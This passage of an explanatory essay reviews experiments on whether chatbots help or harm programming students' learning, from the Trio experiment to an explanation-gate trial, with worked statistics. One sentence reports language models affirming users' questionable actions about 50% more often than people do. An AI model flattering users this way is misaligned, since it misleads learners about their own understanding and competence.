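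But that 86% is the average of two people. Judging by the effect size, individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If scores vary as much among people who share a pattern, the standard error is about 15 points for an average of two people and about 10 for an average of four. Another two people working in the same way could easily have averaged 70%.

Larger groups would make the averages more precise, but participants would still have chosen their own patterns. Eighteen of the 26 AI users had already used asyncio, Python's built-in library for the same kind of programming, and someone who knew it may have had only conceptual questions left to ask. Poor understanding may also have led to iterative debugging instead of resulting from it, because a participant who was lost would keep sending errors to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin drew up the categories after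 watching the recordings, and other researchers might have divided the same people differently. Anthropic's summary accordingly makes no causal claim about the patterns. To find out whether the follow-up questions help, researchers would have to randomly require some participants to ask them.

### Objections to the Trio experiment

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they give the whole problem to a model, but disputes the finding that AI saved no time. Goedecke calculates that the AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent most of their time retyping code. A faster programmer might learn less from each task but more overall. Someone who learns 75% as much per task, but takes a quarter less time on each, could complete a third more tasks in the same period and learn the same amount.

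This may hold for working programmers, who usually have another task waiting. But the syllabus limits a student's exercises, so finishing the averaging function early makes up for nothing unless the student spends the spare time studying. Leaving out the retypers also means comparing a self-selected part of the AI group with all of the other group. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, is better evidence that AI can save time on these tasks. The AI users were significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, but did much worse on the quiz.

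Participants had only thirty-five minutes to learn the library and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show what they would have known a month later. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge this limit, as does Anthropic. People who never took in an idea have nothing to forget, so an immediate quiz can still identify them, but it can't measure how quickly they would catch up the next time they used Trio.

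Goedecke also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already an old model. A newer model might have explained things better, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks correctly, and a model that made fewer mistakes might have left participants with fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin make a similar argument about coding agents, which they expect to cause larger losses in learning because people do less of the work themselves. Balepur and colleagues' comparison of an agent with a limited chatbot also suggests this.

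The participants weren't students, which is a bigger limitation for teachers. They were new to Trio but not to programming, so they could read the generated code and knew how to look for a bug. Complete beginners can do neither, so they might lose more by using a chatbot, or they might be so stuck without one that it leaves them better off. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but only four of the 52 participants had three years' experience or less.

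Participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee of 150 dollars and were told to hurry. Both groups worked under these conditions, so they don't invalidate the comparison, but only the AI users could respond by having the AI do the work. The result probably applies best to people who mainly want to finish, such as many students the night before a deadline.

### Participants who used AI anyway

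Before the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin ran two pilots on a different crowdworking platform, and many people in the groups without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used AI by copying out the instructions and pasting back the results. In the second, with 107 people, the researchers gave stricter warnings, but about 25% still used AI. Some participants also used it on the quiz. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, and used the recordings to check that people followed the rules.

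When learners in the no-AI group secretly use AI during the task, any loss in test scores from using AI tends to look smaller than it is. For example, if using AI lowers a learner's score by 15 points, and 35% of the no-AI group secretly use it and lose just as much, the measured gap between the groups is only 65% of 15, or about 10 points.

Secretly using a chatbot during the test raises a participant's score, which can bias the result in either direction. The measured learning loss will be too small if people who have just lost a chatbot are the most likely to open another one, and too large if people in the no-AI group have been using one throughout. An online trial that only asks participants not to use AI therefore deserves less weight than a supervised trial of the same size.

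### Programming students

Talandron-Felipe (2025), in *Efficiency or Understanding?*, found a loss among students who were much more like the one with the averaging function. The 30 second-year computing students had completed two programming courses but still had trouble putting the basics together. In a supervised computer laboratory in the Philippines, they had two hours to write three programs, one of which dropped a student's lowest grade and averaged the rest. Talandron-Felipe let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT.

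The ChatGPT group produced 39 correct and complete programs out of 45, compared with 28 for the other group. After a 15-minute break, everyone retook the 20-point test they had taken at the start. The ChatGPT group's average rose from 9.20 to 10.87, and the other group's from 9.40 to 12.40. Many of the ChatGPT users had pasted in whole problems and gone back to the chatbot whenever the output was wrong. The others had built their programs a few lines at a time. They had looked things up in their notes, so some of their larger gain may have come from reviewing the material. With 15 students in each group, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .04).

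Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, tested understanding by asking 24 undergraduates to explain their solution and how it used a technique they had just learned from a video. Students who had ChatGPT write the whole solution performed better on the task, but they didn't consistently understand more. Those who relied on it very heavily and those who hardly used it both tended to show weaker understanding. But the researchers split the students by both experience and access to ChatGPT, which left six in each group, too few to establish much.

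Other trials with programming learners found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) studied 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions and gave some of them access to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The children with Codex did far better during training. On an immediate unassisted test, they scored 61.3% and the others scored 62.9%. A week later, they were somewhat better at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. They also felt more eager to continue learning to program. Codex is now very old, but this is one of the few trials that lasted more than one sitting.

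In a larger and more recent trial at the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 452 students in an introductory course to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or with no AI. According to Contractor and Reyes's (2026) summary in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, both AI groups scored higher than the no-AI group on the exercise, but their gains on a supervised test without AI were within a tenth of a standard deviation of that group's. The analysis left out 177 of the 452 students, which could have biased the comparison if different kinds of students were missing from each group. Lehmann and colleagues' two laboratory experiments likewise found no significant overall effect.

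Scores earned with a chatbot can't show what students are able to do without it. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) describes a trial in a C course in which two groups of students swapped access to ChatGPT between assignments. Whichever group had ChatGPT wrote better code and finished the lab tasks faster. One would expect that result whether or not anyone had learned from using it.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 trials with students in various subjects and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unassisted tests. This average is weak evidence about programming, since only three of the trials involved it and none of those found a clear effect on an immediate test. It also combines results for ordinary chatbots and specially designed tutors. Contractor and Reyes excluded studies of professionals and studies with fewer than 50 people, so the average doesn't include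 the losses found by Shen and Tamkin and by Talandron-Felipe.

### A gain from an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment is the best evidence here that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly assigned computer rooms to allow or forbid AI, and gave students in the AI rooms ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. Proctors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, both unannounced.

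Students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference was less certain (p = .068). Graders also rated their second essays somewhat higher. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used ChatGPT, and the estimated gain for those who did was larger, at 0.41 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 a week later.

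Some students broke the rules on the immediate test despite the proctors, and those with AI access did so more often. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Neither the proctors nor the students reported violations in the second session, so rule-breaking is less likely to have distorted its results, though they are less precise.

To explain the gain, Contractor and Reyes model a student who divides effort between research and writing. Using the chatbot as a tutor makes each minute of research more productive. But when the chatbot writes the essay, the student can hand in good work without knowing the topic, so they put less effort into both activities. The effect on learning is the gain from tutoring minus the loss from delegation, and in this experiment the gain was larger on average. Consistent with this, students with chatbot access spent about as long on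 the task as the others but spent more of that time reading and searching.

The model also predicts that students who delegate should lose their advantage once the chatbot is gone. Students who used ChatGPT only to write for them submitted much better first essays than the control group, by 1.5 standard deviations, but a week later their unassisted essays were no better. Their test scores, which had been higher than the control group's, were now lower. This fits the prediction, but these students were only 9% of the AI users, about six people, and they had chosen to work that way.

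The gain may not carry over to a first programming course. The test covered topics such as gene editing, not writing, so students could get help with their sentences and still do the thinking that the test measured. In a programming course, writing and debugging code are among the skills students are meant to learn. Having a chatbot do either is cognitive outsourcing, because it replaces practice in the skills being tested.

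### Asking for answers and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After a practice session of 5 to 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

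In the first fractions experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. That comparison was seriously flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, a check that AI users could pass by copying answers. The control group therefore lost far more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before practice began. The gap was smaller, at 71% versus 77% (0.20 standard deviations), and the AI group was no longer significantly more likely to skip problems. In the reading experiment, the AI group answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more questions.

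Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked it for solutions solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The groups had done about equally well on the test before practice, so a difference in ability may not explain the gap.

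A fourth group of 37 people had access to the assistant but said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group had used AI, so AI use can't explain the difference. Some of it may be chance, but the people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined, in ways that three easy problems couldn't detect. If so, the people who asked for answers may have differed from the control group too.

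The experiments also measured something narrower than learning to program. Most adults have seen fractions before, so the loss may reflect missed practice or less willingness to try more than a failure to learn something new. The researchers tested people only minutes after taking the assistant away, so they don't know whether the effect lasts. They asked people not to use outside help, but anyone in the control group who used a chatbot throughout would have made the loss look larger.

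### Years of practice

No experiment is likely to withhold chatbots from programmers for years, so longer-term evidence has to come from records of what people did anyway. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record whether anyone uses AI, so Yao looked for traces that it might leave in practice submissions. A user who pastes in a model's solution should get more problems right first time, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into one score and compared it with how much each person's contest rating rose after ChatGPT's release, using roughly this model:

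change in rating = α + θ × AI-like practice + γ × earlier rating

Among the 5,283 active users whom Yao couldn't link to the rosters of two elite programming contests, those with an AI-like practice score one standard deviation (1.48) higher gained about 18 fewer rating points (θ = −12.24). That is about 6% of the average gain of about 300 points. Yao found no clear relationship among the 1,407 active users on the contest rosters.

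Those two contests ban AI and supervise their finals in person. Among people who started competing after coding assistants arrived, those whose practice had become more AI-like did slightly better in the finals of one contest, the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Yao interprets this to mean that qualifying rounds without AI eliminate people who let it replace their practice and leave those who use it to practise better. This would reconcile the results, but Yao infers it from the pattern and did not directly measure how anyone used AI.

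The score may partly reflect something other than AI use, because someone who practises on easier problems would also get more of them right first time and might improve more slowly. The shift towards AI-like practice didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. On the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to give a correct first answer, newer users were no more likely than older ones to succeed on their first attempt. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so the ratings may not measure unassisted skill. Yao calls the difference between the two groups suggestive, because more of the contest-linked users had stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis.

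*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics word problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems about graphs, which they couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but didn't fall when they were supervised. A general decline in motivation should have affected both kinds of problem and both settings, so students were very probably using AI. According to Fan's summary, scores on supervised tests of retention also fell, while unsupervised scores rose.

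Records like these can show that a pattern is widespread, that it lasts for years and that some explanations don't fit it, but not how much a particular student would have learned without the chatbot. This is because nobody assigned students to use it, and those who did may have differed from the other students from the start.

### What was randomized, and when the test came

Fan reports that in another trial, *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), 120 undergraduates took a surprise test 45 days after studying either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In the table, SD stands for standard deviations.

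| Study | Randomized | Time of test | Unassisted result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Access to AI | Immediately | 0.74 SD lower |
| Talandron-Felipe | Access to AI | 15 minutes later | About 0.8 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to AI | Immediately | 0.20 to 0.45 SD lower |
| Bassner and colleagues | Access to AI and type of chatbot | After the exercise | No clear difference |
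| Lehmann and colleagues' experiments | Access to AI | Same session | No significant difference |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Access to AI | Immediately and after a week | No clear difference, then 0.41 SD higher (marginal) |
| Contractor and Reyes | Access to AI | Immediately and after a week | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD higher |
| Barcaui | Access to AI | After 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |
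| Yao | Nothing | Over about three years | Slightly smaller rating gains, except among contest-linked users |

All the trials in the table randomized access to AI, so differences in what they randomized can't explain why some found losses and others gains. None of them randomized how people used the chatbot. Trials that randomize the kind of help, as Bastani and colleagues did in mathematics and Sankaranarayanan did with an explanation gate, better test the claim that explanation requests protect learners.

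The timing of the test doesn't explain the split either. Both immediate and delayed tests have shown losses as well as gains. In the two trials that tested people twice, AI users' advantage shrank a little in one and grew in the other, but neither change was clear.

Rewards and time limits fit the results better. Contractor and Reyes, like Lehmann and colleagues, rewarded correct answers on the test, and participants couldn't leave early by finishing the task quickly. Learners who saved effort with the chatbot therefore had a reason to use it to learn more. Shen and Tamkin, like Liu and colleagues, paid a flat fee, and their participants could finish fastest by taking the answer. Homework is closer to these experiments, which found losses, because a student can stop as soon as the program works. The trials also differed in subject, participants and test, so rewards may not explain why the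 results differed. An experiment could check by giving everyone the same chatbot and exercise and paying only some of them for what they could do afterwards.

None of the trials with programming learners tested them more than a week after they last had access to the model. Kazemitabaar and colleagues waited a week, but their participants were children using Codex.

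## Why learners misjudge how much they understand

Students who never take an unassisted test have to judge their understanding from how the work went. The student with the averaging function finished the exercise in a few minutes, and the program returned 6. Speed and a working program are reasonable signs of understanding when a student works alone, because a student who doesn't know how an average works will probably get stuck or see an error. With a chatbot, neither sign is much use, because the work goes quickly and the program runs whether or not the student understands it.

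Even before chatbots, learners could mistake ease for understanding. Lehmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and others, in which physics students learned more from working on problems in class than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A chatbot may also tell students that they are doing well. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the actions were questionable.

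Calibration is the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. When perfectly calibrated people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). The paper also summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. Those people were judging work they had done with AI, whereas a learner has to judge what they could do without it, which is harder.

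### Ratings of learning and actual gains

At the end of their two laboratory experiments, Lehmann and colleagues asked all 176 participants to rate their learning progress on a five-point scale. They then compared the ratings of people with and without ChatGPT, adjusting for how much each person had actually improved. Leaving out the other control variables, the model is:

rating = 0.34 × access to ChatGPT + 0.15 × gain in questions solved

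Access is 1 for people who had ChatGPT and 0 for the others, so among people who had improved equally, those with ChatGPT rated their progress 0.34 points higher. In the model, solving just over two more questions is associated with the same increase, and the average gain was four or five questions. The estimate is imprecise (p = .044), and the true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large.

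Participants gave these ratings just after a 20-question test without ChatGPT, in which the software confirmed each correct answer. They therefore had good evidence of what they could do alone, and a student who has only handed in homework might misjudge more. The ChatGPT group rated the same gain more generously than the others did. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular test score, so the ChatGPT group may have been too generous or the others too modest.

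The experiments don't show that ease caused the higher ratings, and nobody reported how easy the lesson had felt. Adjusting for the number of exercises completed didn't change the difference in ratings, so ChatGPT users didn't rate themselves higher simply because they had seen more of their programs work.

Shen and Tamkin found the opposite in their Trio experiment, where the group without AI reported learning more. The two results are compatible because Shen and Tamkin didn't adjust the ratings for quiz scores, and their AI users had learned much less. If someone with ChatGPT in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments had improved by four fewer questions than someone without it, the model would predict a rating about 0.26 points lower (0.34 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.26). The ChatGPT user would report learning less but still overrate what they had learned. Shen and Tamkin's AI users may have done the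 same. Comparing the ratings of AI users and non-users with equal quiz scores would test this.

Their participants were also experienced programmers, who may be better than beginners at noticing when they don't understand something. The AI users found the Trio tasks easier than the other group did but the quiz about as hard, so the quiz may have corrected some false impressions. The quiz can't be the whole explanation, because Lehmann and colleagues' participants had also just taken a test. Balepur and colleagues' agent users also reported understanding less, so learners sometimes notice a gap, even if they underestimate its size.

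### "The Widening Gap"

Much of the discussion of false confidence among beginners goes back to *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), which observed 21 students from a first programming course at a small American university. The students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that read numbers until the user entered zero and then reported whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

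Twenty of the 21 finished, but ten struggled. Some misread the problem or started coding without a plan, and others followed a bad suggestion from Copilot. The other 11 mostly knew what they wanted to write, and either used the tools to write it faster or ignored them.

Several of the struggling students described their work in ways that didn't match the recordings. One said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor" and asked it for instructions without the full answer, but ChatGPT gave both. The student read the first instruction, then scrolled down to the code and copied it. They later asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?", although their program passed every test. Another student said that ChatGPT had helped to validate their own problem solving, although it had supplied the solution. A successful student made a similar mistake, claiming not to have used Copilot when the researchers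 had seen them typing out its suggestions.

The study replicated one from 2018, before these tools existed, in which Prather and others gave the same problem to 31 students. Eleven ran out of time, and all eleven realised that they couldn't solve it. In 2024, nine of the ten students who struggled reached a working program with AI. The researchers believe these students wouldn't have solved it alone, though they can't know. If they are right, the tools kept the students from failing, and so from finding out that they were behind.

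Prather and colleagues inferred the "illusion of competence" from what students did and said, without testing what they had learned. The students all came from a single class taught by one of the researchers. Students who struggled also tended to have lower grades, so the study can't show that AI caused their difficulties.

In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*, Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026) studied 12 students in a second-year algorithms course. In each of three sessions, the students watched a lecture, programmed the algorithm with help from a human tutor, an interactive animation or a chatbot, and then took a quiz without that help. Each student used all three kinds of help, in varying order. Students' confidence in their ability rose more after using the chatbot than after working with the tutor, but their quiz results were lowest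 after the chatbot and highest after the tutor.

This test supports Prather and colleagues' observation, though it included very few students. But confidence rose most after the animations, which students had hardly used interactively, so a false sense of progress evidently doesn't require a chatbot. The students still preferred the tutor to the chatbot, so they seem to have known which had helped them more. The researchers measured confidence on a five-point scale before each session and a seven-point scale afterwards, which makes the size of the changes hard to interpret.

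In *Observing Without Doing* (2025), programming students' stated attitudes to chatbots again often conflicted with what they did. Training may improve self-assessment, however. Before a training session in *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), students' confidence in their ability to learn with a chatbot was not clearly related to their performance (r = −.15). Afterwards, the more confident students tended to perform better (r = .54). The sample was small, and the students were judging their skill at using a chatbot, not their understanding of code.

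### Why prior knowledge matters

Checking code takes the same knowledge as writing it. A student who doesn't know that dividing by zero crashes a program can't write the missing line in the averaging function or see that it is missing. Weaker students may therefore learn less from a chatbot's answer and be less likely to notice that they have. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) similarly argues that fluent output can be most persuasive to the learners who know least.

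Lehmann and colleagues tested the first half of this by splitting their participants at the median score on the test before the lesson.

| Estimated effect of ChatGPT access | Lower scorers | Higher scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises completed in the lesson | 1.4 more | 2.6 more |
| Final test score (out of 20) | No change | 2.6 higher |
| Final test score among people who completed equally many exercises | 0.95 lower | 0.7 higher |

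The difference between the groups was statistically significant in both test-score rows. Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT harms the learning of students with less prior knowledge is stronger than their results support. These students understood less of what they covered, but they covered slightly more and did no worse on the test overall. The average score before the lesson was only about 3 out of 20, so dividing students by that score mainly separates complete beginners from people who knew a little Python.

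Learners' earlier scores had no clear relationship with how many solutions or explanations they asked for. The weaker learners may therefore have got less out of similar answers, possibly because they couldn't yet follow the code.

There is less evidence that weaker students are worse at noticing what they don't understand. Lehmann and colleagues don't report whether lower scorers overrated their progress more than higher scorers did. In "The Widening Gap", the students with the most difficulties also made more negative remarks about their own ability. One of them said "I gave up too soon" while working, and only afterwards said that ChatGPT had validated their ideas. So some weak students notice that they are lost, but seem to forget it once the program works.

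Some studies have found that less skilled people gain most from AI, but mainly while they are using it. Riva and colleagues describe 5,172 customer-support agents who were given an AI assistant. The least skilled and experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled hardly benefited. Agents kept part of their gains when the system went down, so they had apparently learned something. This is the best counterexample to the finding that gains depend mainly on continued use, although these agents already had the job and could learn from suggestions based on their best colleagues' replies.

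A three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, also in Riva and colleagues' review, separated assisted from unassisted work more clearly. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers', but on a later task without AI, only the seniors had improved on average. This matches the split Lehmann and colleagues found, though in a very different kind of work. So a teacher who looks only at assisted work could conclude that a chatbot is helping the weakest students most when they are learning least.

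### Whether trust follows correctness

A student could be right to trust a chatbot's answers on every exercise in a course without understanding the code well enough to explain any of it. But learners who accept wrong answers as readily as right ones can't judge the output.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 advanced students at the University of California San Diego. The students attended a lecture on GitHub Copilot, then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a Python program of about 23,500 lines. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen further and 37% said it had fallen.

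The students' reasons suggest that they were responding to the output they saw from Copilot. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Over a third of all students commented that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do parts of the task. Throughout the study, students tended to disagree that they believed its output when they weren't certain it was correct.

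Students' agreement that they could predict Copilot's behaviour rose from 2.6 to 3.6 out of 5 after one lecture, before they had used it on anything substantial. Of the students whose trust rose after that lecture, 40% reported a fall after the project. Shah and colleagues say that trust increased on average throughout the study, but average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* (2025) describes long-term trust as still unclear. The study didn't compare each student's trust with how often Copilot was right for that student, so it can't show whether anyone trusted it the right amount.

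Beginners may be less careful about trusting AI. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which students in earlier courses trusted AI assistants more than those in later ones. They also describe an experiment by Perry and others in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. More experience with chatbots may not solve this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) summarises research by Huynh and Nguyen, which found that familiarity makes people more willing to adopt AI, while the ability to check its output depends on AI literacy and a habit of verifying.

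*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared students' behaviour with the chatbot's correctness, though not in programming. In autumn 2023, 182 students at Johns Hopkins University used GPT-4 during quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The researchers used a model to label each of 315 conversations for whether the chatbot was correct, whether it addressed the student's question and whether the student followed its advice. Teaching assistants graded the final answers.

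Students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the question wrong in 46 conversations, but followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students didn't rely on AI too much, but the chatbot was wrong much less often than it was right, so students had fewer chances to follow bad advice. They followed its advice in 131 of the 212 conversations where it was correct and relevant (62%), and in 30 of the 56 where it was wrong (54%). That difference could easily be due to chance. On these figures, students were cautious about the chatbot in general but not very good at telling when it was wrong.

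The labels are rough, because students still got the question right in 17 of the 30 conversations labeled as following wrong advice. The students also had little experience with ChatGPT, which had temporarily replaced the human peers who usually helped them. Students who now use chatbots every day may rely on them more.

In the largest group of failures, 66 conversations, students followed correct, relevant advice and still got the question wrong. In one, the chatbot correctly told a student that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student divided by 20, apparently the temperature in degrees Celsius, but the formula needs kelvins. Another student who got the same formula divided by 293 and answered correctly.

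## Requiring an explanation before generated code can be used

The student who divided by 20 had the right formula but didn't check what kind of temperature it needed. An explanation gate is meant to make learners check whether they can explain the model's code before they use it. In Sankaranarayanan's 2026 experiment, the most direct test of a gate with novice programmers, learners who had to pass the gate later repaired their programs much more often than learners with unrestricted use of the model. The difference is probably real, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from explaining.

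### How the gate works

Sankaranarayanan built the gate, called VibeCheck, as a plugin for Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. The learner asks for a feature, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code. Normally the learner would then click "Apply" to add the code to the project, but VibeCheck first opens a box where the learner must explain the code's causal logic, such as how it updates the program's state (the data it keeps track of, such as the courses someone has chosen). A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades the explanation from 1 to 5. If the score is 3 or more, the learner can use the code. If it is lower, the learner gets guiding questions and can try again.

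The grades are based on the SOLO taxonomy, which the education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis devised to describe how well the parts of an answer fit together. A weak answer misses the point or lists unconnected facts. A "relational" answer, which VibeCheck requires, connects the facts to explain why something happens. The best answers also apply the idea to new cases. Relational is usually the fourth of the five levels, so a 3 from VibeCheck may not mean the same as a 3 from another tool.

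Suppose the model has written a function that adds a course to a student's timetable. These two invented explanations show the difference:

- **Fails:** "This function enrols the student in the course and updates the page."
- **Passes:** "The function waits for the server to reply, because the page should show the course only if the server has saved it. If the server refuses, the function undoes the change so the page matches the saved data."

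The first explanation is true, but a learner could write it from the function's name alone. The second gives the reason for the wait and what would go wrong without it.

In the experiment, the gate stopped its 26 users 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each. They made 412 attempts to explain the code, an average of 2.4 per stop and most often two. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they repeated their prompt or the code's variable names without saying what caused what. Learners typically reached the required level after the first round of guiding questions, so many passed with some help.

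The median user spent 14.2 minutes in total at the gate, roughly two minutes per stop and less than a minute per attempt. Each explanation therefore needed only a few sentences.

### Building a program and then repairing it

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 novices, who were students or had attended coding bootcamps, through the platforms Prolific and UserInterviews.com. They had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler with React, a JavaScript library for interactive web pages. One group of 26 wrote the code by hand, another had unrestricted use of the assistant, and the third had the same assistant with the gate. Everyone then lost access to AI and had 30 minutes to fix a bug that Sankaranarayanan had put into the program.

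The fault affected what happened when someone added a course. The page has to send a request to a server, which takes a moment to reply. In simplified form, the working code looks like this:

```
const reply = await fetch('/enroll');
if (reply.ok) { showCourse(); } else { undo(); }
```

Here `fetch` sends the request, and `await` makes the function wait for the reply. If the server has saved the course, the page shows it. If not, the function undoes the change, which programmers call a rollback. The faulty version has no `await`, no check and no rollback:

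```
const reply = fetch('/enroll');
showCourse();
```

The page now shows the course immediately, whether or not the server has saved it. This would usually look fine on a fast connection. Sankaranarayanan simulated a slow connection, on which a course appeared but vanished when the participant refreshed the browser. Participants had to work out why these "ghost courses" disappeared and fix the code themselves.

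| | By hand | Unrestricted use | Explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average build score | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Requirements completed | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Average build time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Time counted as "active thinking" | 88.4 min | 18.5 min | 36.3 min |
| Successful repairs | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

Both AI groups built much better programs than the manual group, and the two AI groups' build scores didn't differ significantly (p = .64). But only six of the 26 unrestricted users could repair the program, compared with 16 of those who had used the gate.

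The gate added about 16 minutes to the average build. Across the whole group, that was roughly seven hours of extra work for ten more successful repairs, or 43 minutes per additional repair. That much extra time could be a problem for a company with a deadline, but it is much easier to justify in a course, where students are supposed to spend time understanding code.

Sankaranarayanan calls the unrestricted group's result a "collapse of competence", but nobody tested before the experiment whether these participants could repair such a program, so they may never have had the skill. This looks like what Ginac calls non-construction, where a person never forms a theory of the program.

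The manual group is harder to compare with the two AI groups. Sankaranarayanan confirmed that everyone in those groups had working enrolment code before the fault was introduced. The manual group had completed only 42% of the requirements on average, so some of its members may not have written that part of the program. Any who had to repair a prepared version were working on someone else's code.

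### How certain the difference is

The repair rates of the two AI groups differed by 38.5 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.385 ± 1.96 × √(0.231 × 0.769 / 26 + 0.615 × 0.385 / 26) = 0.385 ± 0.247

The interval runs from about 14 to 63 points, so the gate may have made the difference for anywhere from about one learner in seven to nearly two in three. An effect at either end would matter to a teacher, but the larger one would justify much more effort.

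The gated group's repair rate was 7.7 percentage points lower than the manual group's. The same calculation gives an interval from 33 points lower to 18 points higher, which is too wide to show whether the groups differed or were about equal. Narrowing the interval to ten points on each side would require about 170 people per group.

A chi-square test checks whether the three repair rates differ by more than chance would explain. Forty of the 78 participants succeeded, so if the groups were really the same, each should have had about 13.3 successes and 12.7 failures. For each of the six counts, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number:

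χ² = (18 − 13.3)²/13.3 + (6 − 13.3)²/13.3 + (16 − 13.3)²/13.3 + (8 − 12.7)²/12.7 + (20 − 12.7)²/12.7 + (10 − 12.7)²/12.7

Without rounding the expected counts, the total is about 12.7, whereas Sankaranarayanan reports 13.8. The p-value changes only from .001 to about .002, so the conclusion is the same.

Some of the survey percentages also don't match the group sizes. Sankaranarayanan reports that 72% of the gated group at first found the gate annoying or an obstacle, but no whole number out of 26 gives 72%. Of the 16 who repaired the program, 64% reportedly said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look, which is also impossible with a whole number of people. Some participants may have skipped the survey. The discrepancies are small, but they are a reason to check the results against the raw data, especially when so much depends on one experiment.

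### The epistemic debt formula

Sankaranarayanan also turns the results into a measure of epistemic debt:

epistemic debt = average build score − percentage of people who repaired the program

This gives an epistemic debt of 69.3 points for unrestricted use (92.4 − 23.1) and 27.6 for the gated group (89.1 − 61.5), so the gate reportedly reduced the debt by 41.7 points. The manual group's debt would be −4.0 (65.2 − 69.2), and it is unclear what a negative gap in understanding would mean.

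The build score measures the average quality of the programs, while the repair rate is the share of people who fixed one particular fault. If a group has a build score of 90% and a repair rate of 60%, dividing the second by the first doesn't show that each person understands two-thirds of their code.

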